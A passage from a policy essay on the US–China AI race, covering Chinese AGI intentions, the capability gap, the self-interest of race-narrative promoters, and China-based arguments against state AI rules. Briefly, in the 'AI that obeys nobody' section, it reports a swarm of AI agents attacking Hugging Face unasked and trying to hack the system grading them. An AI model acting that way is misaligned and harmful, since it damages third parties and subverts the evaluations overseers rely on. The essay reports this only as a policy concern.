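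But Beijing would probably risk a war only if it believed that a lead in AI would be decisive, and critics find that premise the least convincing. In *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, Graylin accepts that the competition is real but questions the belief that the first country to reach human-level AI wins a permanent advantage. Critics who argue that a lead means little cannot easily also argue that it would frighten China into attacking, unless Chinese leaders overestimate its importance. They might, particularly if American executives keep telling them that a lead is decisive.

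### AI that obeys nobody

Bauschard also finds a contradiction in Amodei's September essay. Amodei says AI systems may escape human control when he discusses safety, but assumes they will obey the state when he discusses China. A system that escaped would serve neither the CCP nor the United States, whichever built it.

Amodei was thinking of a recent case in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face without being asked to, and tried to hack the system that was grading their work. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over the entire internet.

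Amodei's case against a Chinese lead allows for this danger, in a passage that Bauschard quotes. He expects Chinese projects to run alignment risks (the danger that AI systems pursue goals their developers did not intend) that he says American companies "are carefully preventing". If the Chinese projects get through those risks, they could use the technology to dominate democracies. So a Chinese lead could end badly whether or not the systems obeyed their developers. But the swarm that alarmed Amodei came from an American company, and he acknowledges milder incidents elsewhere, including at Anthropic. The test results for DeepSeek's model suggest some difference in care between the two countries, but it may be smaller than Amodei implies.

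Losing control of AI systems could also be worse than an autocratic lead. An AI-enabled dictatorship might last a very long time, but its rulers would still be people, who can die, quarrel or change their minds. If AI systems wiped out humanity, there could be no recovery. AI Futures Project was most concerned about loss of control and would have preferred the United States and China to stop racing, yet it still recommended strict enforcement of chip controls to anyone who wanted America to win. If loss of control is the greater danger, a lead is valuable mainly because it gives developers time to make their systems safe, so a country that used its whole lead to go faster would waste it.

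## Is China racing for the same prize?

China competes hard in AI, and by late 2026 its best public models were only months behind the best American ones. But there is little public evidence that its government is racing to build superhuman AI to dominate other countries permanently. People who warn of a race often treat China's competitiveness, its technical progress and its government's aims as one claim, so each impressive Chinese model looks like proof of a plan for world domination. Sales figures and state budgets can show that China competes, and test scores can show how close it is, but none of these can show what Chinese leaders would do with superhuman AI or whether they expect it to exist.

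Hardly anyone disputes that China is competing in AI. Chinese developers had built seven of the 28 top-ranked language models in March 2026, according to Caixin's *Why Beijing Is Playing It Safe With AI* (2026). That month China's legislature approved the 15th Five-Year Plan, which covers 2026 to 2030. In DigiChina's *Technology in China’s 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026), a collection of specialists' comments, Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute for International Economics counted 52 mentions of AI in the plan, compared with six in the previous one. He also noted the phrase "fierce international competition". He thought the plan was strikingly similar to the Trump administration's own in treating AI as a strategic contest.

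### What the government has published

China's main national AI programme, the AI+ Initiative, aims to get people to use the technology. The government announced it in 2024 and wants to integrate AI into 90% of the economy by 2030, as The Star's *China’s five-year plan emphasises ‘orderly’ AI development amid global tech volatility* (2026) reported. Transformer found no reference to AGI or superintelligence in the initiative. The initiative's most urgent priorities are to boost the economy and deal with demographic problems.

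The Five-Year Plan (English translation hosted by WKO, Austria's federal economic chamber) likewise calls for AI to forecast the output of new energy sources, help local clinics diagnose patients, and do jobs that employers struggle to fill. It also calls for AI in "public security management" and "cyberspace governance", which in China include policing dissent and censoring the internet. VandeHei (2026), in *Inside China's mind on AI*, described Chinese officials as focused on widespread domestic use that they can "monitor and steer". A government with these aims could do its citizens great harm without building superintelligence.

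China's 15th Five-Year Plan mentions AGI in only part of one sentence, which encourages work on AI agents, robots and swarms of cooperating systems "while actively exploring pathways towards general AI". The term had not appeared in a major national policy document since a brief mention at a 2023 meeting of the Politburo, the party's leadership body, according to *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026), an issue of the newsletter AI Safety in China from the Beijing consultancy Concordia AI. Johanna Costigan, a DigiChina contributor, pointed out that the government's annual work report, released at the same time, did not mention AGI, which she took to mean that officials regard it as a longer-term goal.

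Translators disagree about whether the Chinese phrase means AGI. A translator at CSET explained that Chinese writers usually use it for broadly capable AI, not for AI that resembles human thought. But Xinhua, the state news agency, used "artificial general intelligence" in its own English report, *China to advance smart economy, promote digital, intelligent development* (2026). ChinaTalk's *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement* adds that the plan treats AGI and general-purpose language models as separate things. ChinaTalk is probably right, because there is no need to explore pathways towards general-purpose models that Chinese companies already sell. A box on brain research also sets the aim of building "a brain-inspired general intelligence system", but the plan gives no date for this aim or for AGI.

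Several specialists see the government's approach as practical. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment told Transformer that the CCP has long asked what a technology can do for its economic, political and social goals five years from now. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution thinks Chinese developers are running different races, to make models efficient, get people to use them, and build them into machines. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI says this suits a country with strong industry and plenty of data from particular sectors. However, *China's next five-year bet on AI*, by Rebecca Arcesati of MERICS, a German think tank, argues that Beijing regards AI as unlike any other general-purpose technology. Arcesati expects Beijing to bet heavily on robots.

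### Chips and money

How a government uses its chips is better evidence of its goals than its published plans. Developers train a frontier model on a very large number of chips working together, so a government determined to reach AGI first would probably gather chips from several companies for one project. Transformer reported in May 2026 that the Chinese government had made no concerted move to do so. The Five-Year Plan even promises "market-oriented" construction of data centres.

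Planners do want to link data centres across the country, apparently to keep scarce chips in use. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China wrote in DigiChina that the national computing network would send work to data centres with spare capacity. This helps many businesses run small jobs, but it is much less useful for training one enormous model, because the chips have to exchange data constantly. The planners also promised feasibility studies for "ultra-large-scale intelligent computing clusters". A cluster like that could train a frontier model, so a decision to build one under state control would be a real change.

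American companies also spend far more. Zhipu, a leading Chinese developer, has raised about $2 billion from investors and its stock market listing, while Microsoft alone has put $13 billion into OpenAI, according to Transformer. In April 2026 Chan told a House committee that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend $650 billion that year, in testimony Brookings published as *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*.

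The comparison with Zhipu exaggerates the difference because Zhipu is a start-up, whereas Alibaba can pay for AI out of its income from online shopping and cloud computing. Amadori and colleagues also report a Chinese announcement of 1 trillion yuan, roughly $140 billion, for AI and robotics.

Low spending is also weak evidence of low ambition when a foreign government restricts what a company can buy. Chan attributes China's priorities partly to limited access to compute and capital, but the spending figures are consistent with another explanation, that Chinese leaders doubt AGI is near. If limited access is the main reason, they might race for AGI once they had the chips, and supporters of export controls could credit the controls with preventing a race. If doubt is the main reason, more chips would mostly lead to more chatbots and factory robots.

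### The "dangerous fiction"

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a professor at Cambridge University's Centre for the Future of Intelligence, has made perhaps the best-known argument that the race is imaginary. In *The Most Dangerous Fiction*, which Amadori and colleagues quote at length, he writes that the idea of the United States and China racing to dominate the world through AI started as "a fiction" and largely remains one. If only American companies are trying to reach superintelligence first, China can be a serious competitor in AI without being in that race.

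Ó hÉigeartaigh set out much of his evidence in a 2025 article for The Wire China, written with the researcher Kristy Loke. They reported that most of China's influential policy advisers doubted that AGI was imminent, and thought current methods were promising but probably not enough to reach it. China's top leaders had not made AGI a national priority, and there was no sign of a large state project to build it. A 2024 party resolution on economic reform had pointed towards stronger rights for private businesses, which would be unusual if the state were about to take over its AI industry. The government had also supported a new Chinese counterpart to other countries' AI safety institutes. They concluded that there is a race to AGI, but that it is between American companies.

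The academics Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung reached a more guarded version of this conclusion in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (October 2026). They wrote that China is not obviously behaving, "at any rate in public", as if it wants to beat the United States to superintelligence. They did not see the secrecy and technology controls that marked the nuclear arms race. They added that the US government has not consistently behaved like a racer either, since it has repeatedly loosened its controls on chip exports to China.

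These sources overlap. Yi-Ling Liu based the Transformer article on research with Ó hÉigeartaigh, and Rendall and colleagues rely partly on his work. Together they make a good case that, as far as outsiders could see, the Chinese state had not committed to a race for superintelligence. They do not show that China's ambitions are harmless. According to Janes, a defence publisher, the Five-Year Plan prioritises the army's move to "intelligentised" warfare, with an emphasis on AI and autonomous systems. Taiwan has reason to worry about that whatever Chinese leaders think about AGI. The "fiction" thesis therefore undermines the story of a race to a decisive strategic advantage, but it is a much weaker objection to Anthropic's claim that the two countries are in an ongoing contest.

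### Evidence that China wants AGI

Several heads of Chinese AI companies say they want to build AGI. In September 2025, Wu Yongming of Alibaba called AGI a certainty and said the ultimate goal was superintelligence, according to Johnson (2025), writing for the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington think tank. Zhipu has had AGI as its long-term goal since its founding, according to Geopolitechs' *An exclusive interview with Zhipu CEO*. The blogger jacquesthibs (2026) reported in *Trump on superintelligence* that by November 2026 the company wanted its next model to be "fully self-training". That would be a step towards recursive self-improvement.

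Chinese AI companies may have a different goal from their American competitors. In Reuters' *Partial superintelligence by 2030?* (2025), Zhipu's chief executive, Zhang Peng, said that superintelligence might arrive by 2030 but would probably surpass people only in some respects. Some prominent Chinese scientists believe that AGI will need a body and experience of the physical world, which would make it slower to build than software. jacquesthibs has the impression that Chinese companies now believe in AGI but not yet in superintelligence.

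Johnson argues that these companies should not be viewed separately from the state. The government builds computing centres, funds research and sets standards, and it expects companies such as Alibaba and ByteDance to turn breakthroughs into products. He concludes that the party-state now sees general intelligence as "both attainable and necessary". Chinese companies do work closely with their government, but Johnson infers the party's beliefs partly from a chief executive's speech. The same inference would be wrong in the United States, where the White House adviser Sriram Krishnan dismissed imminent AGI as "a distraction" while the heads of American companies were predicting it.

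A more direct sign of official interest came in November 2026, when *Qiushi*, the party's theory journal, warned that in an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival. According to jacquesthibs, Sheehan called this the strongest language on existential risk in so authoritative an outlet, although it may be only the journal's view and it did not call for slowing down. Days later, Donald Trump met Xi Jinping, China's leader, and said they had agreed on "joint guardrails" for AI. Someone near the top of the party evidently takes superintelligence seriously, at least as a danger. A government that believes it is dangerous could hold back or try to build it first, and Amodei's essays show that one person can be drawn to both.

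China has also begun to guard its technology more closely. On 16 October 2026 its government proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). Amadori and colleagues cite an earlier report that the authorities had warned leading AI figures against travelling to the United States for fear that they might give away secrets. The proposal and the reported warning both weaken Rendall and colleagues' point about missing technology controls.

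But the draft is much less restrictive than nuclear secrecy. It exempts technology already made public in open-source releases or papers, and foreigners could still use Chinese models through websites and apps. The commerce ministry said that most AI technology would remain freely exportable and that one aim was to prevent misuse. A government might want such rules simply because the technology is valuable.

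### Why plans reveal little about secret intentions

A government with a secret crash programme would not announce it in a five-year plan. The budgets the American government published during the war did not reveal the Manhattan Project. Outsiders should therefore expect cautious wording about AGI whether or not China has such a programme.

Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 20% chance of a secret programme (all figures here are invented). She thinks the chance of a plan being cautiously worded is 80% if the programme exists and 95% if it does not. After reading a cautious plan, she should lower her estimate only to about 17%.

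Bold wording would not prove much either. In DigiChina, Ben Murphy, who manages translation at CSET, described the plan as long on aspirations and short on specifics. A phrase about exploring general AI does not commit the government to anything, and officials may include it to please researchers or to avoid looking behind the times.

China's plans can also understate what the country will do. Jeremy Wallace of Johns Hopkins University noted that Chinese clean-energy plans tend to "under promise, over deliver". China added about 950 gigawatts of solar power in five years, far more than its previous plan called for.

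Physical evidence is more useful, because a large AI project needs buildings, electricity and chips. China has so few advanced chips that a large secret project would probably leave its technology companies noticeably short. There is no public sign of such a shortage, which counts against a large programme today but is less reassuring about the future. Rendall and colleagues point out that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, and satellites can't detect a better training method. Chinese leaders could also change their minds and take over a company's existing project.

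### How far behind is China?

The best Chinese open-weight model was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models on 3 December 2026, according to Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), which used scores published by the testing firm Artificial Analysis. Raschka compared downloadable models with closed ones rather than China with the United States, but his figure is a guide to the national gap because the best open model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, is Chinese and the best closed models are American. The figure leaves out closed Chinese models and anything that companies in either country have not released.

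The gap was wider in cybersecurity, where Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that open-weight models were six to seven months behind. Quoting only the three-month figure therefore makes China look closer than it probably is in cyberattack capabilities, where a lead could matter soonest.

Measuring the gap in months can also mislead. Such estimates generally measure how long ago the leader reached the follower's current score. If AI is advancing much faster than before, as Amodei wrote in September, three months covers more progress than it used to, so the difference in ability could grow while the gap in months stayed the same.

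A short gap also doesn't mean that China is about to overtake. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *China Bulletin* (2026) reports that Moonshot, MiniMax and Zhipu have all been accused of large-scale distillation. A company that trains on a leader's outputs can stay close behind, but it would have nobody to copy once it was in front. If the accusations are true, the three-month figure partly measures how fast Chinese companies can follow. They would need much more compute to lead.

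China is nevertheless close behind by one of Anthropic's own standards. In the worse of the company's two scenarios for 2028, Chinese models are only a few months behind American ones. Raschka's calculation suggests that this was already true of public models in December 2026. In the same scenario, China also puts AI to better use than the United States. CSIS's *Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race* reports that surveys of AI adoption in the two countries contradict each other.

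### How a race story can make itself true

Suppose that Chinese officials care mainly about factories and an ageing population. They then read that the American government is racing for "global dominance" in AI, and that American executives expect whoever builds AGI first to stay ahead forever. Even if the officials don't believe this themselves, they fear that the Americans do and would use AGI against China, so they start a crash programme. American intelligence agencies discover it and report that China is racing. The original warning about China was false, but it now seems to have been right, and each country has a good reason to go faster.

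Scholars of international relations call this a security dilemma, in which one side's steps to protect itself look threatening to the other. Rendall and colleagues warn that China may feel compelled to race if the narrative takes hold. According to Computer Weekly's *Martha Lane Fox and other experts see AI arms race as damaging*, contributors to a Cambridge University essay collection similarly argued that the arms-race framing is powerful more because it can become self-fulfilling than because it is accurate.

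Motives are easy to misread because people with very different beliefs support the same policies. Ó hÉigeartaigh notes that some officials want to stay ahead because they expect superintelligence, while others see AI as a normal technology that matters in a tense rivalry. Both groups might vote for the same chip ban, and a Chinese observer could not tell from the vote which group was in charge.

Some signs suggest that the first steps have happened. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. A year later Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke found no such program in China. Samm Sacks of the think tank New America was at an AI conference in Shanghai in the summer of 2025 when the Trump administration published its AI plan. Transformer reported that a Chinese participant told the meeting that the plan's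 opening line about a race for dominance made it very hard for people in China to argue for safety guardrails.

American policy seems to affect Chinese policy. Paul Triolo of the Asia Society Policy Institute wrote in DigiChina that the new Five-Year Plan is sharper and more concerned with security than the previous one, which the government drafted before the main American chip controls. So far, China has responded to American pressure mostly by moving towards making its own chips and software, rather than by racing to build superintelligence.

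The Manhattan Project is a useful precedent. American and British scientists feared that Germany would build an atomic bomb first, but by 1942 the German army had given up on building one before the war ended. The American bomb then led Stalin to speed up the Soviet programme, so the race against Germany helped to start one with the Soviet Union. But Stalin already had a small programme and spies inside the American one, and would probably have wanted a bomb anyway. Chinese leaders can likewise see what AI can do. American talk of a race could hurry them into one, but they might race without it.

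## Is the race narrative self-serving?

Many of the people who promote the race narrative have gained from it, and critics have documented their contracts, investments and lobbying in some detail. The critics have had less success showing that these people don't believe what they say. Even a cynical warning about China could be correct, and some of the critics who allege self-interest have interests of their own.

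### Lobbying in the name of competition with China

The AI Now Institute, which studies how AI affects society, has argued since 2019 that the race narrative is self-serving. Its *US-China AI Race* (2023) collects cases in which companies and their allies cited China to oppose competition and privacy laws, and finds the same argument beginning to appear against rules on AI.

Several of the cases concern Facebook's size. At Mark Zuckerberg's Senate hearing in 2018, a press photographer captured the line "break up strengthens Chinese companies", which he had prepared in case a senator suggested splitting up the company. A year later Sheryl Sandberg, then Facebook's chief operating officer, said that Americans were also worried about the power of Chinese technology companies, and that nobody was going to break those companies up.

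In 2021 a lobby group whose members include Amazon, Apple, Google and Facebook published a paper arguing that a set of antitrust bills would endanger national security. One objection was that the bills would restrict mergers by American companies but not by their foreign rivals. Former senior defence officials followed with a similar letter, and Politico found that all twelve signatories had ties to organisations linked to or funded by big technology companies. The letter is the most troubling of these cases because legislators expect a company to defend itself, but they may take a retired security official for a neutral expert.

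In 2022, a vice president of the US Chamber of Commerce warned that a proposed federal privacy law could hold American companies back in "a global race with China". Such arguments often assume that Chinese companies can do as they like with people's data. The AI Now Institute points out that China has been building up its own data protection law and has enforced competition law against Alibaba and Tencent. So the lobbyists' description of their rivals was partly wrong, whatever their reasons for giving it.

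AI Now does not explain how it chose its cases. The cases show that companies used the argument against particular rules, but not how often they did so or whether it changed a vote. The argument did not persuade the Biden administration, which said in a 2021 executive order that America should answer foreign monopolies with more competition instead of tolerating monopolies at home.

By 2025, companies wanted the government to support them as well as leave them alone. The AI Now Institute (2025) used "AI arms race 2.0" for a period in which the rivalry also justifies subsidies, public investment and export controls, and called the race "a critical asset for US AI firms". In remarks the institute reproduced, its chief AI scientist, Heidy Khlaaf, called such talk "simply a cover" for gaining more power and funding.

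The lobbying record supports calling the race narrative an "asset". Calling it "cover" is a claim about what executives really want, which needs different evidence. AI Now also reports that chip controls closed a huge market to American hardware companies and left Nvidia and Oracle "deeply unhappy". The narrative cannot be serving the whole industry if it deprives the main supplier of AI chips of so many customers.

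### AI nationalism in the Senate

In *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, Leach (2026) studied six hearings on AI that a Senate Judiciary subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024, with 15 hours of testimony from 21 witnesses. Leach sorted the witnesses by the interests they represented and grouped passages of their testimony by how the speaker understood AI. Three ideas recurred: that AI has tremendous benefits, that its development is inevitable, and that American companies are building a technology that promotes the country's values and interests. Leach calls the third idea AI nationalism and argues that it shuts out criticism.

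William Dally, Nvidia's chief scientist, asked senators to balance worries about security and abuse against "preserving the U.S. lead". Rijul Gupta, who runs Deep Media, warned them not to copy China's "state-driven approach" and contrasted it with America's market-driven one. Senator Chris Coons said China wanted its AI to reinforce the CCP's values, and asked how to promote AI that strengthened open markets and democracy.

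Leach coded the testimony alone and gives no counts, so a reader cannot tell how much of it was this kind of talk. Some of the examples don't mention another country and could have come from an executive anywhere. Christina Montgomery of IBM asked for "precision regulation" of particular uses of AI, and Sam Altman asked that new laws spare smaller companies and open-source projects.

Leach also describes the witnesses as overwhelmingly representing the technology industry. The study's own list labels eight of the 21 as industry and three more as partly industry, a large share but not an overwhelming one.

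According to Leach, industry witnesses connected AI with American values, and senators then took up the idea. The order of the hearings makes this doubtful, because Coons spoke at the first, Dally at the third and Gupta at the fifth. Coons may have heard the argument from companies elsewhere. But executives who want something from a committee also have good reason to adopt its language, so the senators may have influenced the industry too.

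### Giving up rules for speed

Law professor Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the belief that every extra month of speed does more for national security than any reduction in risk from oversight. He sums up the attitude as "win first, tidy up later". His evidence comes from speeches, congressional hearings and companies' 2025 proposals to the White House for its AI Action Plan.

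In its proposal, Google asked for federal law to override state rules on frontier models, to create a single framework "focused on protecting national security". Anthropic, in its own, supported the aim of strengthening American dominance and warned that developers might have to move abroad if they could not get enough energy. But Anthropic also wanted more oversight, with the government able to assess any powerful model quickly, so the companies were not all asking for the same thing.

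Abiri's main argument does not depend on anyone's motives. He says giving up safety rules makes sense only if a technological lead lasts, the rules slow developers down considerably, and moving faster without them makes a country safer. He rejects all three assumptions. Against the first, he says the performance gap between American and Chinese systems fell from nine to two percent in thirteen months. Safety rules would be a lot to give up permanently for such a short lead.

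Abiri then explains that the belief survives anyway because it suits companies that want freedom from oversight, politicians who want simple stories, and a public that is quick to see competition everywhere. He cites Ó hÉigeartaigh and a study by Daniel Kahneman and Jonathan Renshon of people's bias towards hawkish choices. If people have such a bias, many would believe in a race even if nobody profited from it.

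His account of motives is also in some tension with his second objection. If well-designed rules often help innovation, as he argues, companies have less to gain from avoiding them. He could reply that a rule can cost a company money without slowing its research, for example by letting injured customers sue.

Abiri finds a similar pattern in Beijing, though he warns that the evidence there is more circumstantial because the government debates policy in private. In July 2023 Chinese regulators kept strict rules on what generative AI may produce but dropped a plan to require licenses for all of it. The pattern suggests that American companies are not the only source of the idea that great-power rivalry calls for lighter rules.

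### Contracts, budgets and a hedge fund

*When the Chips are Down* (Ó hÉigeartaigh, Liu, Hashim and Snell, accepted by the Cambridge Forum on Technology and Global Affairs in 2026) is the fullest history of who promoted the narrative, covering 2017 to 2025. Liu based the article in Transformer largely on it. In an earlier paper, quoted by Amadori and colleagues, Ó hÉigeartaigh wrote that many prominent promoters of the narrative stand to benefit directly through investments, looser regulation and other kinds of influence.

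Some of the gains are easy to document. The Pentagon's budget request for AI rose from roughly $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024. Palantir and Scale AI, which both pressed for a larger AI budget, won large contracts. The government may spend up to $10 billion with Palantir, but that is a limit and not the amount it has paid.

Scale AI won its deal in 2022, before Alexandr Wang told Congress that China was outspending the United States on AI and before he bought his "AI War" advertisement. Those appeals can't have won him that contract, though they might help him win the next one. The Pentagon may also have bought the companies' software because it worked.

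Critics cite Leopold Aschenbrenner's hedge fund as a motive, and it does give him a reason to keep promoting his forecast of an AI boom. But people don't usually stake their careers on a prediction they think is false, so the fund is also evidence that he believed what he wrote.

Perhaps the most revealing part of Liu's history is that the Biden and Trump administrations both said they were racing China, but this goal did not determine their policy on chips. Biden's officials restricted China's supply. Under Trump, David Sacks said that winning meant "the world runs on the American technology stack", which calls for selling chips widely. The organisations with influence had also changed. Biden's officials had drawn on research institutes such as CSET and RAND, while several of Trump's had come from venture capital or from companies such as Scale AI.

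Executives disagreed about selling chips to China. In September 2025, the Trump administration was planning to let Nvidia and AMD sell some chips there in return for 15% of the revenue. At an event that month, reported in Axios' *Race with China divides AI leaders, policymakers* (2025), Dario Amodei said this was "mortgaging our future as a country". Lisa Su, AMD's chief executive, accepted controls on the most advanced chips but saw an opportunity to spread American technology. Both were worried about American leadership, and each favoured the policy that suited their own company.

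### Interest, sincerity and truth

AI company leaders may profit if people believe their warnings that authoritarian rivals are the main danger of concentrated AI power. Their own actions can help show whether they believe the warnings themselves. But neither their financial interest nor their sincerity determines whether the warnings are true. Judging that requires independent evidence about the danger those rivals pose.

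Palantir's interest in warning about China makes its warnings weaker evidence. If the company would warn about China whatever China did, its warnings are not evidence for or against a threat.

Rendall and colleagues compare the technology industry's lobbying with past cases in which groups exaggerated foreign threats. Those groups had privileged access to information and a narrow interest in competitive policies. The comparison fits AI companies only in part. They know far more than Congress about what their models can do, but they have no special insight into what Chinese leaders intend. Legislators therefore have good reason to listen to the companies about AI capabilities, but much less reason to listen to them about China's intentions.

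Wang's claim about spending is probably an exaggeration. It could have been true only of government money, because American companies were already spending far more on AI than Chinese ones.

A person's profit motive and beliefs can be hard to separate. Responsible Statecraft, an online magazine that favours a more restrained American foreign policy, describes the desire for profit and the desire to keep the United States militarily ahead of China as "often intertwined". Liu accepts that some promoters of the narrative are "true believers". Such people also have a commercial advantage, because the Pentagon is more likely to hire founders who are eager to work with it, and a few of them become rich enough to buy full-page advertisements. Whose warnings the public hears can therefore depend on money, even if all the warnings are sincere.

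### When belief and business conflict

The best evidence of sincerity comes from decisions where a person's stated belief conflicts with their business interests. Someone who gives up money for a belief probably holds it. If their belief changes whenever their interests do, we have more reason to doubt their sincerity.

Zuckerberg does poorly on this test. Two years before he warned senators about Chinese competitors, he jogged around Tiananmen Square in what Liu calls a publicity stunt to court the Chinese government. China had blocked Facebook, and the company was hoping to return. He became more critical of China in public after those hopes faded, though he may have sincerely changed his mind about its government.

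In 2018, after employees protested against a military project, Google promised not to build AI for weapons, which meant turning down defence work. It dropped the promise in February 2025, saying that democracies should lead in AI. Google may well have come to believe this, but it did so when it stood to profit from the belief.

Private documents would also be useful. If an executive told Congress that China was about to overtake America, and told investors in the same month that the company's lead was safe, it would be hard to believe both statements. Zuckerberg's notes show that he had prepared an argument, as any witness would, but they reveal no such contradiction. Reports of Altman's 2017 meetings with intelligence officials are more damaging, because he apparently made an alarming claim and could not say where it came from.

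### Is Anthropic an exception?

Ó hÉigeartaigh treats Anthropic as an exception to the pattern of financial benefit, which is too generous where chip controls are concerned. Anthropic buys AI chips rather than selling them, so it loses no sales when the government blocks exports. The controls hold back its Chinese competitors and, because factories can make only a limited number of chips, may also leave more for American buyers. A company in Anthropic's position that cared only about money would probably support them.

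The support puts Anthropic at odds with Nvidia, the most important company in its supply chain, and with an administration that awards large contracts. The harm to Anthropic is real but hard to measure.

In September 2025, Anthropic stopped serving companies under majority Chinese ownership, wherever they were based. A purely selfish company would have supported the chip controls and kept selling its models to these businesses. Amodei said in February 2026 that cutting off firms linked to the CCP had cost several hundred million dollars in revenue. That is the company's own figure, and the decision also had a commercial advantage because it made distillation harder. Still, the decision is better evidence of conviction than essays about chips.

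Anthropic has given something up for its position on China, but it has been more flexible about other autocracies. WIRED reported in July 2025 that Amodei had told employees the company would seek investment from the United Arab Emirates and Qatar. He admitted that this would probably enrich dictators and said he was not happy about it, but he thought it was difficult to run a business on the principle that no bad person should ever benefit from its success.

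### The charge of regulatory capture

Opponents of AI regulation say that companies such as Anthropic are self-serving in the opposite way, by exaggerating the dangers of AI to achieve regulatory capture. Regulatory capture occurs when an industry shapes the rules, or the agency that enforces them, for its own benefit.

In November 2026 Amodei proposed a law that would require frontier developers to assess risks, undergo outside testing and accept evaluators inside their companies, and would let the government block risky training. Developers would also have to wait, perhaps for 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture", as Axios reported in December 2026 in *AI leaders beg*.

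Parts of the plan could work the way Sacks fears. Anthropic can afford evaluators and risk assessments more easily than a start-up can. Limiting the rules to frontier developers spares most small companies, but a start-up would have to begin complying just as it became a serious competitor. Regulators would also need technical advice, and many of the people qualified to give it work for the regulated companies.

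The waiting period is harder to explain as self-interest. It would most hurt the company in front, because its rivals could use the delay to catch up. Anthropic is one of the leading companies, so it would be volunteering for a rule that could shrink its lead.

Sacks also has financial interests in AI. Liu lists Meta, Amazon, Palantir and Elon Musk's xAI among Sacks's investments. Meta and xAI compete with Anthropic, while Amazon is one of its main backers, so it isn't obvious which outcome would make him richer. If a possible gain were enough to prove bad faith, legislators would have to dismiss both Amodei, who wants rules, and Sacks, who opposes them.

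### Who funds the critics?

Transformer discloses its own connections. Its main funder, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), also funds the centre where Liu works as a journalist. The foundation has given money to CSET and RAND, two of the institutions that Liu says shaped Biden's chip policy. It once gave OpenAI $30 million, and its former chief executive joined Anthropic in 2025.

Liu names all of these organisations in her article and describes Amodei as a key figure in spreading the idea of a race. She was criticising people close to the source of her publication's funding, which makes her criticism somewhat more credible.

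A bigger weakness is that the critics rely on one another. Shakeel Hashim edits Transformer and co-wrote *When the Chips are Down*, so the article and the paper are not independent evidence. Abiri also cites Ó hÉigeartaigh to explain whose interests the Regulation Sacrifice serves, so several works that seem to agree about motives depend partly on the same scholar.

Abiri teaches at Peking University, a Chinese state university. Dismissing his case against American deregulation as a service to his employer would repeat the mistake of judging a claim by who gains from it. Anyone can check, regardless of his employer, whether the gap between American and Chinese models shrank in thirteen months.

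## Has the threat of China been used to defeat rules on AI companies?

Since 2024, companies and their allies have repeatedly cited China in American fights over AI rules, winning some and losing others. They seem to have had the most success with an executive order. Donald Trump cancelled it in May 2026, saying he did not want to endanger America's lead over China, and signed a weaker version twelve days later. In the other cases, there is good evidence that people used the argument but little that it decided the result. Most of the rules would have reduced America's lead very little.

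### California's SB 1047

SB 1047 would have required developers of the largest models to send safety plans to California's attorney general and to be able to shut their models down. The attorney general could have held developers liable if a model they controlled caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024). Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047* that the requirements mostly amounted to having a safety policy, telling the state what it was and following it.

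Transformer reported that Marc Andreessen's venture capital firm, Andreessen Horowitz, paid for a website warning that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". In a letter to the bill's sponsor, Senator Scott Wiener, Andreessen Horowitz (2024) said more cautiously that the bill would weaken America's global lead in technology.

OpenAI also wrote to Wiener that August to oppose the bill. It argued that federal rules would do more to preserve America's advantage over "countries like China", and cited a *Washington Post* column that Sam Altman had published less than a month earlier. The column had not mentioned state laws. Wiener replied that OpenAI had not criticised a single provision of the bill, according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024).

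The California legislature passed the bill anyway, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), he objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, although smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous. He thought it could give the public a "false sense of security". These objections concern the bill's design, not its effect on competition with China. But he also worried about holding back innovation, and companies may have raised China with him in private, so the message doesn't rule out that the argument about China influenced him.

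### A ten-year ban on state laws

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most laws on AI for ten years, without replacing them with federal rules. *The AI Race Isn't Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026) quotes the leader of a technology trade group who called the ban "important in the race against China". Advertisements for the ban said "we can't let China get the upper hand". Senator Ted Cruz, announcing a hearing that month, said America would beat China by innovating, not by imposing "European style regulations" on developers.

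The ban failed in July, when the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. Cruz voted with the majority. Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader, had warned that if America fell behind China on AI it would "fall behind everywhere", but he also voted to let states keep regulating AI.

Quinlan (2025) reported in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* that in November Republicans were again circulating language to override state AI laws. In December, Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge such laws in court.

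By June 2026 some legislators were offering something in return for overriding state AI laws. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft that would override those laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The FRONTIER Act, which they introduced in July, would require licensed outside evaluators to check AI companies for catastrophic risks.

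### Advertising, elections and copyright

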